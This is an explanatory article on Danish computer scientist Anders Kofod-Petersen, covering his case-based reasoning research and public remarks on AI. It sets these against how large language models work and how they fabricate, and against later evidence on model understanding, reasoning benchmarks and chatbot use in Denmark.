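# Anders Kofod-Petersen on ChatGPT and large language models

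## His career and research, and how a language model works

Anders Kofod-Petersen is a Danish computer scientist, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim and a former deputy director of Denmark's Alexandra Institute. He now works on applying AI in industry. Much of his research concerns case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar past one. The chatbot ChatGPT instead uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer requests.

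There is no known dated statement by Kofod-Petersen about ChatGPT. His NTNU staff page, *Anders Kofod-Petersen*, lists publications up to 2019 and talks up to 2016, so both lists end years before ChatGPT's release. There is much better evidence of how he built AI systems, what he wanted them to be able to explain, and where he was working when ChatGPT appeared.

### Career

Kofod-Petersen wrote his master's thesis at NTNU in 2002, on robots that adapt by genetic programming, a technique that evolves programs through mutation and selection. His 2007 doctorate, also at NTNU, was on ambient intelligence, which is computing built into a place to detect who is there and what they are doing, and respond to it. His later papers cover city traffic lights, fashion recommendations, a digital body map on which cancer patients mark their pain, and a program that picks armies for the tabletop game Warhammer.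 One of the last, from 2019, combined case-based reasoning with an artificial neural network, the family of programs that includes language models.

By 2017 he was deputy director of the Alexandra Institute and an adjunct professor of applied AI at NTNU. NordForsk, the Nordic research funder, described the institute that year as a non-profit company that turns inventions in computer science and IT into innovation. According to a later speaker biography, Response-ability.tech's *Dr Anders Kofod-Petersen*, he also managed the institute's Data Science and Engineering Lab and led DABAI, a public-private big data project with a budget of 117 million Danish kroner. The biography is undated, but the summary of his talk puts AI in its 65th year, which suggests about 2021 if counted from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the start of the field.

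*Anders Kofod-Petersen*, a listing on the business site companydata.dk, names him as director of the company PiedBoeuf from 20 August 2021, and NTNU gives PiedBoeuf as his main occupation. OpenAI released ChatGPT fifteen months later, in November 2022, according to *ChatGPT is a powerful tool that students must learn to control*, an article in Copenhagen Business School's CBS Wire. So he was a company director in applied AI at the time, with a commercial interest in firms adopting the technology. It is less clear exactly when he left the Alexandra Institute, because neither biography gives a date and he could have become PiedBoeuf's director before leaving.

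### Case-based reasoning

*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) is the standard account of the method. Agnar Aamodt later became Kofod-Petersen's regular co-author in Trondheim. A case consists of the findings (what the situation looked like) and the solution (what to do about it). The program works through a cycle of four steps.

1. Retrieve: compare the new situation with the stored cases and take the closest.
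2. Reuse: apply that case's solution, fitted to the new circumstances.
3. Revise: check whether the solution was right, and repair it if it wasn't.
4. Retain: store the result as a new case, so that the program has more to draw on next time.

In *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008) accept that a case can be seen as a very long rule, with the findings as the "if" and the solution as the "then", but they also list differences. A case records one particular occasion rather than a general pattern. It needs only a partial match to be used, whereas a rule needs an exact one. Cases can also be large and repeat each other, while rules are supposed to be small and mutually consistent.

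Partial matching requires a way to judge similarity. Many systems compare surface features, value by value. CREEK, the system that Aamodt developed and Kofod-Petersen built on, also places every case inside a network of general knowledge about the domain. In the hospital version, the code LK4 stands for a particular room, which the network classifies as a doctor's office, which is in turn a kind of location. The program can therefore find similarities between situations even when their descriptions don't match word for word. This requires more computation and a good deal of modelling by hand.

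### The hospital-ward study

*Case-Based Reasoning for Situation-Aware Ambient Intelligence* (Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt, 2009) reports the main test of this approach. The program had to recognise what kind of meeting was going on in a hospital ward, so that it could fetch the information the staff would need.

Three years earlier, *Contextualised Ambient Intelligence through Case-Based Reasoning* (Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt, 2006) had set out the design. In 2005 a medical student spent a month following staff at St. Olav Hospital in Trondheim and recorded the room, the time, the people present and their roles, and the patient concerned in each situation. The student recorded 197 situations in the cardiology ward and 163 in gastroenterology. The cardiology situations fell into eight types, including the ward round, the examination and the discharge meeting. The researchers took one consultant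 physician's situations, classified about two thirds by hand to serve as stored cases, and used the last third to test whether the program could classify situations by itself.

Their worked example is the pre-ward round, the morning meeting where a doctor and a nurse go through the patients. In a stored case, a certain doctor and nurse are in an office at 9:10, with the goal of evaluating a patient's treatment. The new situation has the same people and office at 9:15. CREEK retrieved the stored case with a match of 88% and reused its goal and five tasks: get the patient's name, get any changes since yesterday, examine the medication, get new test results, and note changes in treatment. The stored meeting had an electronic patient record available but the new one did not, so CREEK adapted the case by searching for other sources of the test results, and proposed the paper chart or the ward's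 administration system.

Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt then compared this plan with the student's notes and wrote that it easily covered what had happened. That slightly overstates the result, because the plan matched four of the five steps. In the notes, the nurse reported the blood test, but the program had not listed the nurse as a source for that step. The example was also about as easy as retrieval can be, since the two situations involved the same people in the same room five minutes apart. The 88% measures how alike two situations are, not how often the program is right.

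According to the 2009 abstract, the reasoner "performs at an acceptable level" in the test, despite some issues with the implementation, but the abstract gives no figure. For comparison, 66 of the 197 cardiology situations were pre-ward rounds and 65 were ward rounds, so a program that always answered "pre-ward round" would have been right about a third of the time. Hospital wards also run to a timetable, and Kofod-Petersen observed in *Challenges in Case-Based Reasoning for Context Awareness in Ambient Intelligent Systems*, a 2006 paper on the method's difficulties, that the place and time largely determine what kind of meeting is under way. The study is therefore decent evidence that the method can work in an orderly setting, but weaker evidence that it can work in less predictable ones.

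A working product would also have to collect its data through sensors, whereas a person with a notebook collected the observations. In their 2006 design paper, Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt acknowledged that sensors might not readily detect people's roles or which patient they are discussing. They treated this as an engineering problem and set it aside. They also left open how the program should learn once it was running.

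Kofod-Petersen took up that last question in the paper on difficulties, where he names four: getting the first cases, coping with too many of them later, deciding when to run the cycle, and knowing whether a classification was correct. Some have simple answers. A ward program can run whenever its user changes rooms, or at regular intervals, as one robotics group did every seven seconds. Correctness is harder to judge. He gives the example of a travel assistant that infers its user is hungry and suggests an Italian restaurant. If the user eats Chinese food instead, the inference may have been wrong, or the user may just have wanted something else. Asking every time would annoy people until they switched the assistant off, so he leans towards watching what the user does next. In a ward, it tends to become clear sooner whether a classification was correct, because the work follows set procedures.

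Stored cases also become outdated. In *How to use contextual knowledge in medical case-based reasoning systems*, a survey of the field, Montani (2011) considers the method well suited to medicine because each case records a decision together with its circumstances. But treatments change quickly, so someone has to keep updating the case base. If a hospital stopped doing so, its program would keep repeating old practice.

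### What he wanted a system to explain

In 2007 Cassens and Kofod-Petersen, in *Explanations and Case-Based Reasoning in Ambient Intelligent Systems*, argued that a system has to be able to explain its own behaviour if users are to trust it, and that designers should build it around that ability instead of adding explanations at the end. The 2008 paper on CREEK breaks the demand into five goals, which Aamodt, Jörg Cassens and a colleague had drawn up earlier:

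- transparency: how the system reached its answer
- justification: why the answer is a good one
- relevance: why a question the system asks matters
- conceptualisation: what the system's terms mean
- learning: teaching the user about the subject itself

CREEK supported transparency, justification and conceptualisation. For transparency, it drew the links between a new situation and the stored one, such as a shared nurse and two shared roles. For conceptualisation, a user could look up the code SPL8 in the network and find that it stood for a nurse with a given role and office. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues consider justification more important than transparency in many situations, because a bare trace of the reasoning may not satisfy a user and can do harm.

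In their example of justification, CREEK had treated 10:02 and 10:40 as close. When asked for the reason, it displayed that the two times were 95% similar, given that times in the data ran from 9:50 to 16:10. According to a footnote, the program stored clock times as whole numbers, as if an hour had a hundred minutes. By the clock, the two times are 38 minutes apart in a span of 380, which makes them 90% similar on a simple linear scale. The error did no harm here, but a user could find it because the program displayed the comparison it had actually made.

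### How a language model picks the next token

A language model has no case base. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The formula raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all tokens:

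probability of token i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score j) over all tokens j

Suppose the text so far is "Kofod-Petersen took his doctorate in", each year is a single token, and only three years can come next. The scores here are invented.

| Next token | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% |
| 2006 | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% |
| 2008 | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% |

The program then draws a token according to these odds, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. With these numbers, it would give a wrong year about one time in three. Developers can make the top-scoring token more likely, whether or not it is correct, by dividing all the scores by a number below one, called the "temperature". A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the right year to about 87%. If 2006 had the top score instead, the same setting would produce the wrong year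 87% of the time.

A wrong year can be the most probable continuation because the training procedure doesn't check whether statements are true. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in real text, and the procedure adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. For grammar, or for facts that thousands of documents repeat, the likely continuation is usually also the true one. But the year of one person's doctorate may appear in only a few documents or in none, and it can't be worked out from patterns in the language. The model has learned that a year belongs in that place, probably one that fits the rest of the career, so it produces one in the same even tone as everything else. A fluent statement like this that is false or has no source is a fabrication, often called a hallucination. Because each token becomes part of the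 text used to predict the next, a wrong year can also lead the model to produce a thesis title that matches it.

The Copenhagen Business School article *Artificial intelligence is not magic* also describes ChatGPT as calculating how to string words together, and compares its hallucinations to a person talking gibberish. The description is fair, but the comparison is misleading because a plausible but wrong year is harder to spot than gibberish.

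Developers later train the model on good example answers, and then on ratings or automatic checks of its own answers. This can make "I don't know" a likely continuation where it used to be rare, but the effect depends on how answers are scored. If a right answer gets one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get zero, a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right gets a quarter of a point on average, so training on these scores teaches the model to guess.

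Another approach is to use search tools, which look up web pages and add their text to the model's input. If that input includes NTNU's page with "2007" on it, 2007 becomes by far the most likely next token. This greatly improves accuracy on obscure facts. Ordinary errors remain, because the search can find the wrong page or the wrong Anders, and the model can misreport a correct page.

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most with tasks where such steps are useful, such as mathematics, programming or planning a search, and the model can also catch its own mistakes. However, the steps are predicted tokens like the rest of the output, and they can't supply a date that is in neither the training data nor the input.

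### The two methods compared

Kofod-Petersen's papers on CREEK predate ChatGPT by more than a decade, so the technical comparison that follows is not his assessment of ChatGPT.

The clearest difference between CREEK and a language model is where each stores its knowledge. When CREEK mistook a meeting for a pre-ward round, an engineer could open the stored case behind that answer and delete it if, for example, it was mislabelled. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numerical settings, and no single setting holds a fact such as the year of a doctorate. To correct an error, developers have to retrain the model or put the right document into its input.

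CREEK and language models also differ in how they explain their answers, for the same reason. CREEK's picture of a match shows the links that produced it. When a user asks a language model for its reasons, the model generates more text by predicting tokens in the same way. That text may well be accurate, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that it describes the computation behind the first answer.

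CREEK could also be wrong. A program of this type may still return the nearest case when it encounters a kind of meeting it has never stored, and that case's solution may be useless. But the stored case is a real one that somebody observed, and the weakness of the match is visible.

ChatGPT, however, has a much wider scope than CREEK. CREEK needed a month of observation and a hand-built network to tell eight kinds of meeting apart in one ward. ChatGPT could write haiku, cover letters and software code within months of its release, as CBS Wire reported, and nobody had to model any of those domains by hand. Search tools have since made the two designs more alike, because a model that finds a document and adapts its contents to a new question is doing something close to CREEK's retrieve and reuse steps. The revise and retain steps have no such ready counterpart. Unless developers add a check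 and a memory, the system doesn't test whether its answer was right or save anything for the next user.

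## What he has said in public about AI

Kofod-Petersen's known public statements about AI date from 2015 to 2020. The fullest is a 2020 podcast interview, in which he talked about language technology, responsibility and regulation. He spoke mostly as someone who builds systems for companies, so he said more about how organisations buy and use AI than about what it can do.

### 2015 and 2018

In 2015 he wrote an opinion piece, "Roboter kan ikke alt" ("Robots cannot do everything"), for Ytring, the comment section of the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. NTNU lists only the title, which could fit an article about factory robots, elderly care or machine intelligence in general, so the title is not evidence of what he thought about language.

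Three years later, as deputy director of the Alexandra Institute, he was one of 23 politicians, researchers and business people interviewed for Microsoft's *Kunstig intelligens i Danmark* (2018), a report on the prospects for AI in Denmark. Microsoft, which sells AI, reported that 87% of them expected AI's effect on Danish society to be positive or very positive. It did not publish individual answers, so his is unknown.

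It did quote him twice. He said the most important thing was to have skilled people, and not only in technical subjects. He called this a long, hard pull that begins with what children learn in their first year at school, and said Denmark had not yet adapted its education to a new kind of learning. Others in the group had similar concerns. Their most common worry, at 57%, was that Denmark would not educate and retrain people in time.

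In the other quotation he said that a system must be able to "rationalise" its own behaviour, and that transparency and information are key. Microsoft printed this in large type above a discussion of who is responsible when a driverless car harms someone, but left out his reasons. To rationalise can mean to give the real reasons for an action or to make up respectable ones afterwards. He probably meant the real ones, since he had argued in 2007 that users need explanations to trust a system.

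### The 2020 interview: AI projects and the people they need

Response-ability.tech's interview with Kofod-Petersen is undated, but its introduction lists him as a speaker at the 2020 conference, which Response-ability.tech elsewhere dates to October. He therefore gave the interview about two years before ChatGPT's release, while he was still deputy director of the Alexandra Institute. His conference talk was also in October 2020, slightly earlier than its summary suggested.

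His main advice to companies was to treat an AI project as a change to the organisation. He joked that a company that saw it as an IT project would do better to give him half the money, keep the other half and do nothing. An ordinary computer, he said, is like a hammer that sits on the desk until somebody uses it. Newer systems do work that companies used to hire people for, such as parts of customer service, and may prompt the user to do something. He compared this to getting a new colleague made of silicon.

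One use he mentioned is predicting which customers are about to leave. A bank could buy an accurate program for this and still achieve nothing. Its staff have to trust the predictions enough to contact those customers, and they need permission to offer better terms, and an IT department can't arrange most of this.

This is also why he wanted social scientists on such projects. He compared AI work to building a house, which takes a plumber and an electrician as well as a carpenter. He estimated that about 80% of the institute's staff came from the natural sciences, and the rest included anthropologists and people with economics backgrounds. Without someone who understands the users, he said, the result is "another black box in the corner going bing". But he thought anthropologists should learn more about technology, and that they had too often reported what they observed without recommending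 what to do about it.

In 2018 Kofod-Petersen said AI work needed skilled people from outside the technical subjects, and in 2020 he named anthropologists as an example. He also still thought there were too few technical specialists.

Kofod-Petersen supported his advice with experience rather than figures, and he ran an institute that sold this kind of mixed team. He was more specific in criticizing public IT purchasing. He said Danish authorities spend two years writing requirements that are obsolete by the time they finish, then two more building a system that becomes obsolete too. He liked agile development, in which a team builds software in short rounds and adjusts as it goes, but he didn't think the answer was simply to work faster. He warned that breaking everything into small pieces leads people to act before they think.

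### Danish language technology

Kofod-Petersen's favourite success story was the Alexandra Institute's open-source repository of tools for natural language processing (getting computers to handle text and speech), which any company could use. Most research in the field was on English. He said that a few years earlier the Danish industry had been more or less non-existent, and companies that wanted to work with Danish were each doing the same groundwork. He found this "completely idiotic" when they could do it together. The institute therefore ran the repository so that small companies would not have to start from scratch.

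The argument is a good one for a small language. Basic tools cost about as much to develop for Danish as for English, but far fewer customers will pay for them, so a small company may not find it worthwhile to develop them alone. It is harder to judge from his remarks whether the repository succeeded, because he gave no number of users, named no product built with it, and was describing his own institute's project. Elsewhere in the interview he proposed testing the institute's work by whether customers can carry on by themselves and so don't call back, but he didn't say whether the repository had passed that test.

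His closest known assessment of language models came in 2020, while he was explaining the project. He said modern methods would generally beat humans on most standard language tests, "as long as it does not involve too much proper understanding". He didn't say what he meant by proper understanding or give an example of a task that required it, so it is unclear whether he thought better models would overcome this weakness.

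Later in the interview he argued that a program can't be morally responsible for what it does, and as part of that argument he said of AI that "it doesn't know anything". The remark has little bearing on how well a program handles language.

He also worried about errors caused by drift, but didn't mention fabrication. A model learns from past data, the world changes, and the model's predictions get worse without anyone noticing. The bank's program, for example, might have learned its patterns before a rival cut its fees. Kofod-Petersen doubted that companies in general were good enough at detecting this. He recommended ordinary scientific method. Before building anything, a company should ask what it is trying to do, what it needs for that, and how it will test the result and its robustness.

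### Responsibility and the courts

When asked to define responsible AI, Kofod-Petersen said it doesn't exist. He said that a program is amoral, so only the people using it can act responsibly, and that the same standard should apply to a decision whether a human or a machine makes it.

He gave the example of American software that, as he described it, learned from thousands of verdicts to predict how many years a person should spend in prison. If its sentences are unfair, he argued, it learned that from the courts, and blaming the program is a way to avoid talking about the courts. COMPAS, the best-known American program of this kind, instead estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the judge decides the sentence. His point about bias still applies, because arrest records reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes.

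He then went further and said courts should use AI, because engineers can take a program apart and adjust it until people are happy with the results, which nobody can do with a judge. According to Response-ability.tech's summary of his talk that October, he similarly called certain properties of AI methods the best thing that had ever happened to ethics and fairness. He didn't name the properties there, but he probably had in mind that programs can be taken apart and adjusted.

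Engineers can take CREEK apart much more easily than a language model, but any program is easier to test than a judge. A tester can give a program the same case a thousand times, change only the defendant's ethnicity, and count how often the answer changes. This wouldn't work with a judge, who would recognise the case the second time.

He didn't address two difficulties. First, one judge's prejudice affects only that judge's cases, but a flawed program can repeat the same error in every court that uses it. This weakens his claim that he couldn't think of any unethical AI that wasn't just automating what humans already do, because automation can make an old wrong much more widespread. Second, adjusting a program until people are happy requires them to agree on what a fair sentence is. Engineers can't settle that, although a program might expose the disagreement, which he would probably have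 counted in its favour.

In 2018 he demanded that systems be able to explain their own behaviour to people. The courtroom argument was about what engineers can repair. The two positions are compatible, but they are about different questions, so comparing them can't show whether his view had changed.

### Consumer pressure or regulation

Kofod-Petersen generally preferred customer pressure to regulation as a way to get companies to build AI responsibly, though he thought there was "room for some sort of regulation somewhere". He thought regulation was far too difficult and that needing it was an admission of failure. The organisers overstated his position when they advertised the episode as covering how to encourage responsible AI "without involving regulation".

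He assumed that companies do what earns them a surplus, so behaving properly becomes good business if customers pay the companies that do and avoid those that don't. Consumers were increasingly concerned about how companies used their data, so a company that could show it treated data sensibly might gain an edge. He conceded that this hadn't happened yet, and that the only sustainable business model at the time was for "doing things improperly". He blamed this partly on consumers not realising that they give up their data in exchange for free services. To see what they are worth, he suggested dividing Facebook's value by its number of users. The result is what investors expect to earn from each user over many years, which isn't the same as what the user gives up, but it does show that the service isn't really free.

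Customers can only punish harm they notice, and the people an AI system harms are often not its customers. Kasper Støy, a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, gave the example in Microsoft's report of a bank that rates people's credit by their religion or ethnicity. The bank is the customer for the software. A rejected applicant may never learn why, and the bank's other customers have no reason to leave. The problem is worse in Kofod-Petersen's courtroom example, because a defendant can't take the case to a competing court. Lisbeth Bech Poulsen, then IT spokesperson for the Socialist People's Party, told Microsoft that removing laws would always make things easier for somebody, but that the laws in this area also protect citizens, for example from needless surveillance.

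Two of his own remarks strengthen the objection. He complained that "huge monster companies" had been allowed to monopolise the digital world, and a monopoly's customers can't switch to a competitor. He also said that those who buy AI for organisations lack the competence to judge it and are buying "smoke and mirrors". If professional buyers can't tell good work from bad, ordinary consumers are unlikely to do better.

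ChatGPT later offered a partial test of Kofod-Petersen's views on consumer pressure. In DTU's *Why do you think people react so strongly to ChatGPT?* (2023), a professor at the Technical University of Denmark argued that the company behind it had broken a social contract by exploiting public material for its own gain. The people who wrote that material were not necessarily users, and could not undo its use by cancelling an account. Such concerns didn't stop people from signing up. According to a Danish book on AI from Aarhus University Press, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook needed more than four years. Many users had probably never thought about where the text came from, so the growth doesn't show that they didn't mind. This fits Kofod-Petersen's explanation of why consumer pressure builds slowly, though a service can become very large before that pressure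 builds.

The best argument for his view is that lawmakers are slow. Mette Reissmann, a Social Democratic member of parliament, told Microsoft that lawmakers could never compete with digital development. A law that prescribed particular techniques might well go out of date as quickly as the public tenders he complained about. A ban on ethnic discrimination in lending doesn't have this problem, because it applies whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. Ida Auken, then IT spokesperson for the Social Liberal Party, similarly said that much existing law could also be used in a digital world.

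Rules can also help customers apply the pressure Kofod-Petersen wanted. Hanne Shapiro, another of Microsoft's interviewees, suggested that public bodies set criteria for suppliers when they buy AI for critical infrastructure such as finance or energy. That would reward good work commercially, as he hoped, without expecting every consumer to understand the technology. But it would depend on public purchasing, which he considered poor. When he gave the interview, European companies had been subject to the EU's data protection regulation for more than two years, so the law already required some of the sensible treatment of data that he hoped customers would reward.

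Consumer pressure can work when the person at risk is also the customer, can see the problem and can switch to another supplier. It does very little for a rejected borrower or a defendant. Kofod-Petersen's own position allows for this because he accepted some regulation, but the organisers' version, which has no regulation, does not.

### After ChatGPT's release

There is no known statement by Kofod-Petersen about ChatGPT or other language models from December 2022 to the end of 2024. It is therefore unknown whether he thought they understand or reason, how serious he considered their fabrications, how useful he expected them to be to Danish firms and public bodies, or whether he had changed his mind since his remarks of 2020. He may well have commented, since his work was putting AI to use in industry. Any comments might be in the archives of the trade publications Version2, Ingeniøren and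 Computerworld, the broadcaster DR or the political news site Altinget, in podcasts and recorded talks, or in his social media posts.

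## What tests and Danish data show

Two computer scientists in Copenhagen published views on language models in 2023 and 2024. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen thought newspaper headlines overstated what the technology could do, while Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen thought many philosophers underrated it. Later tests have made the 2023 evidence on reasoning out of date, but people still disagree about whether the models understand, partly because they use that word for different things.

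### Understanding and the Othello experiment

Philosophers usually say that somebody knows a fact only if that person has a theory of the world and a reason for believing the fact. Many deny that language models have either. In a 2024 talk, *Hvorfra ved vi, hvad en sprogmodel ved?* ("How do we know what a language model knows?"), Søgaard answered that models of a certain size and quality build something much like a theory of the world. He added that researchers can often work out the reasons behind a model's statements at least as reliably as those behind a person's.

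To illustrate this, Søgaard used an experiment on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so a player has to know the colours of the discs on the board to tell which moves are allowed.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained only on lists of moves. According to a follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the model had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and no information about the board or the rules. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it could learn what was legal but not how to win.

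The researchers then tested whether the model represented the board internally. They trained a second program, called a probe, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white from the model's internal numbers after each move. The probe was far more accurate with the trained model than with an untrained one. The information could still have been present but unused, so the researchers changed the internal numbers to match a slightly different board. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that the model was using the representation to choose moves.

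In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that these also learn the layout of the board. The results were weaker when a model had to produce two moves in a row.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng found the original experiment compelling. In a 2023 statement quoted in *Beyond World Models* (2025), he said language models understand the world to some extent, but warned that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding. Othello, however, is a very small world with fixed rules, and models with much broader training didn't necessarily do as well at board games. Rogers and Luccioni noted in *Position* (2023) that ChatGPT's chess moves looked plausible but were often illegal.

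Søgaard's own later standard would also exclude the Othello model, because it represents only an Othello board. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), he requires a world model to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, with some relations that people can recognise, such as a car being a kind of vehicle. He requires this breadth to avoid having to say that a water clock understands time. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that learning to predict the next token can produce a working internal model of whatever generated the text. Other evidence is needed to tell whether that happens for everyday concepts.

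Models of different languages arrange their words in similar patterns, with the words for "dog" and "cat" in roughly corresponding places. Researchers can line up two such patterns and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated pairs. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only which words tend to follow which. His explanation is that a model is too small to memorise all its training text, so it has to guess, and learning how things in the world are related improves its guesses.

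This argument is stronger than the Othello one, but it supports a modest kind of understanding. Søgaard's definition covers the comprehension of text in its linguistic context and leaves out the situation around it. He also calls the link between words and things "weak" when it runs through another representation, such as a set of images, instead of the world itself. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, said in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that genuine understanding also requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. In his talk, Søgaard had rejected such extra requirements, including consciousness, because he thought they complicated the concept without any gain. They disagree about what counts as understanding, and more experiments on word patterns won't resolve that.

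When Rogers called for a "reality check" in June 2023, she was raising a different question, whether researchers had good evidence for what they said the models could do. The phrase was the theme of that summer's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where she helped run the selection of papers. In IT University of Copenhagen's *ITU-forsker* (2023), she called generative AI a remarkable achievement that was less advanced than many headlines suggested. She also said that training gives a model enough language and enough facts about the world to do real tasks. Søgaard could have agreed with most of what she said there.

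Many researchers remained sceptical two years later. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which Rogers co-wrote, reports a survey with complete responses from 303 researchers in fields including language technology, linguistics and neuroscience. Only 29% considered current systems intelligent. Respondents agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence. The evidence on reasoning has since changed a great deal.

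### Reasoning, from 2023 to 2026

In a typical negative result from 2023, cited by Rogers and Luccioni, Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with one rule changed. One task was addition in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 15 is 43 rather than 42. Someone who understands addition can adjust, if slowly. The models did much worse on the altered versions, which suggested they had learned narrow shortcuts instead of the general procedure.

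Good scores were also hard to trust at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but critics soon questioned the ranking and suggested that the model might have seen the questions in training. Rogers and Luccioni argued that even newly written questions may closely resemble something in the training text, and that nobody had a good way to check. Rogers (2025) added that companies can test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

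*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a much harder test. Physicists supplied 50 research problems with unpublished answers, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. The researchers gave each problem to AI agents, which are language models with tools for running code and, in one version of the test, searching the web. Each answer was a number or set of numbers that would be hard to guess.

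| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra's answers cost about $2.33 per problem. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that those answers were right and the experts' solutions contained errors. They ran each version of the test only once per agent, so small differences in the table mean little.

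The problems weren't entirely new, an objection Rogers and Luccioni had raised about earlier tests. Many were variations on published calculations, and some of the physicists had used AI to help solve them, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers leaked. But memory alone wouldn't have been enough. One problem concerns an object related to a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, while the closest published paper works in five dimensions. An agent had to find or remember the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. With web search available, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas and got the wrong answer, much like adding in base ten when the question asks for base nine. Astra and Opus adapted the formulas to four dimensions.

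So a 2023 statement that language models failed when a problem differed from the familiar version could be accurate for its time, but it would have been wrong as a prediction of a lasting limit.

Whether Astra understands the physics depends on the definition. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) treats a subject as a set of questions and defines understanding it as being able to answer them satisfactorily. Nobody can ask every question, so a tester must use a sample. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, 49 correct answers would give a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to nearly 100%. They weren't random, because the organisers mostly asked physicists they knew, but the result is still strong evidence of understanding on this definition. On Chen's definition it is hardly evidence, because a correct number doesn't show that the agent is embedded in the world.

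Physicists also do more than calculate. Chandra and colleagues describe these problems as "turn-the-crank", meaning that known techniques extend an existing result. Someone has already chosen the theory, asked a worthwhile question about it and turned that question into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, agents were poor at switching to a simpler problem when the original proved too hard, and tended to propose new problems that physicists found uninteresting. The researchers didn't measure these weaknesses and don't predict that they will last.

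Kofod-Petersen's only relevant dated remark is from 2020, when he said that programs beat humans on most language tests that don't need too much "proper understanding". The best models have passed that limit if he meant expert reasoning, but they may not have if he meant something closer to Chen's view.

### Fabrication

In her September 2025 lecture *Large Language Models and Factuality*, Rogers accepted that reasoning models may be more accurate but said they don't solve the core factuality problem. She was also wary of relying on search to fix this, because a system can cite a page in support of a claim that the page contradicts.

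In one of Rogers's examples, the *Columbia Journalism Review* tested eight AI search tools in 2025. It gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Identifying one exact article is harder than answering most everyday questions, and companies have replaced many of the models since.

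Her other example came from a 2024 master's thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen. The students removed the evidence for certain questions from a database and told two models, OLMo and Mistral, to answer "False" when they found no support. In 5–8% of cases the models gave the correct answer anyway. They must have got it from their training or by guessing, so a user who assumed that every answer came from the database would have been mistaken. Answers produced this way could just as easily be wrong.

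Stronger models can also misuse a source. In one physics problem, Opus found a relevant paper and used its starting data instead of the data given in the question. Without web search, it used the right data.

NPR reported in November 2026 that 14% of chatbot answers on US voting logistics were wrong or outdated. This can't be compared directly with the 60%, because the tasks were so different. The 14% also includes errors other than fabrication. A chatbot that gives last year's registration deadline can make a voter miss this year's, but it may be repeating something that used to be true, which is closer to the drift Kofod-Petersen warned about in 2020.

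### Usefulness in Denmark

The best evidence on whether chatbots are useful in Danish workplaces comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter, including accounting, teaching and software development. Users estimated that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour in a full-time week. Humlum and Vestergaard then checked official records of pay and hours and found no measurable effect on either.

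Workers estimated the time savings themselves, so those figures are less certain than the records. Both results are based on the models of 2023 and 2024, and the effects could be larger with current ones. But the results are evidence against any claim from those years that chatbots were already transforming Danish working life.

There was no effect even though many Danes had tried the technology. IDA's *Befolkningens brug af og holdninger til sprogmodeller* (2024), a survey by the Danish engineers' union, found that 56% of the population had tried a language model by November 2024, including 86% of those aged 18 to 29. Among people who had tried one, 64% had used it for work, study or job applications, which is about 36% of the population, though trying a chatbot once is very different from relying on it every week.

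Public bodies expected much larger gains. *Sprogmodeller i Danmark* (2023), a report for KL (the association of Danish municipalities), the pension and benefits institution ATP and the digitalisation ministry, drew on 29 experts. Its introduction suggested that a digital public sector could solve much of its labour shortage while protecting Danish language and culture. This was a forecast, and the report also recommended that authorities work out where the gains would come from.

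So far, however, many public projects were stalling without producing any benefit, according to KL. Authorities were unsure what the law allowed, had no clear framework for using the systems, and had trouble getting data to prepare the models. A better model would solve few of these problems. They fit Kofod-Petersen's 2020 advice that an AI project is a change to the organisation, although he was talking about AI in general.

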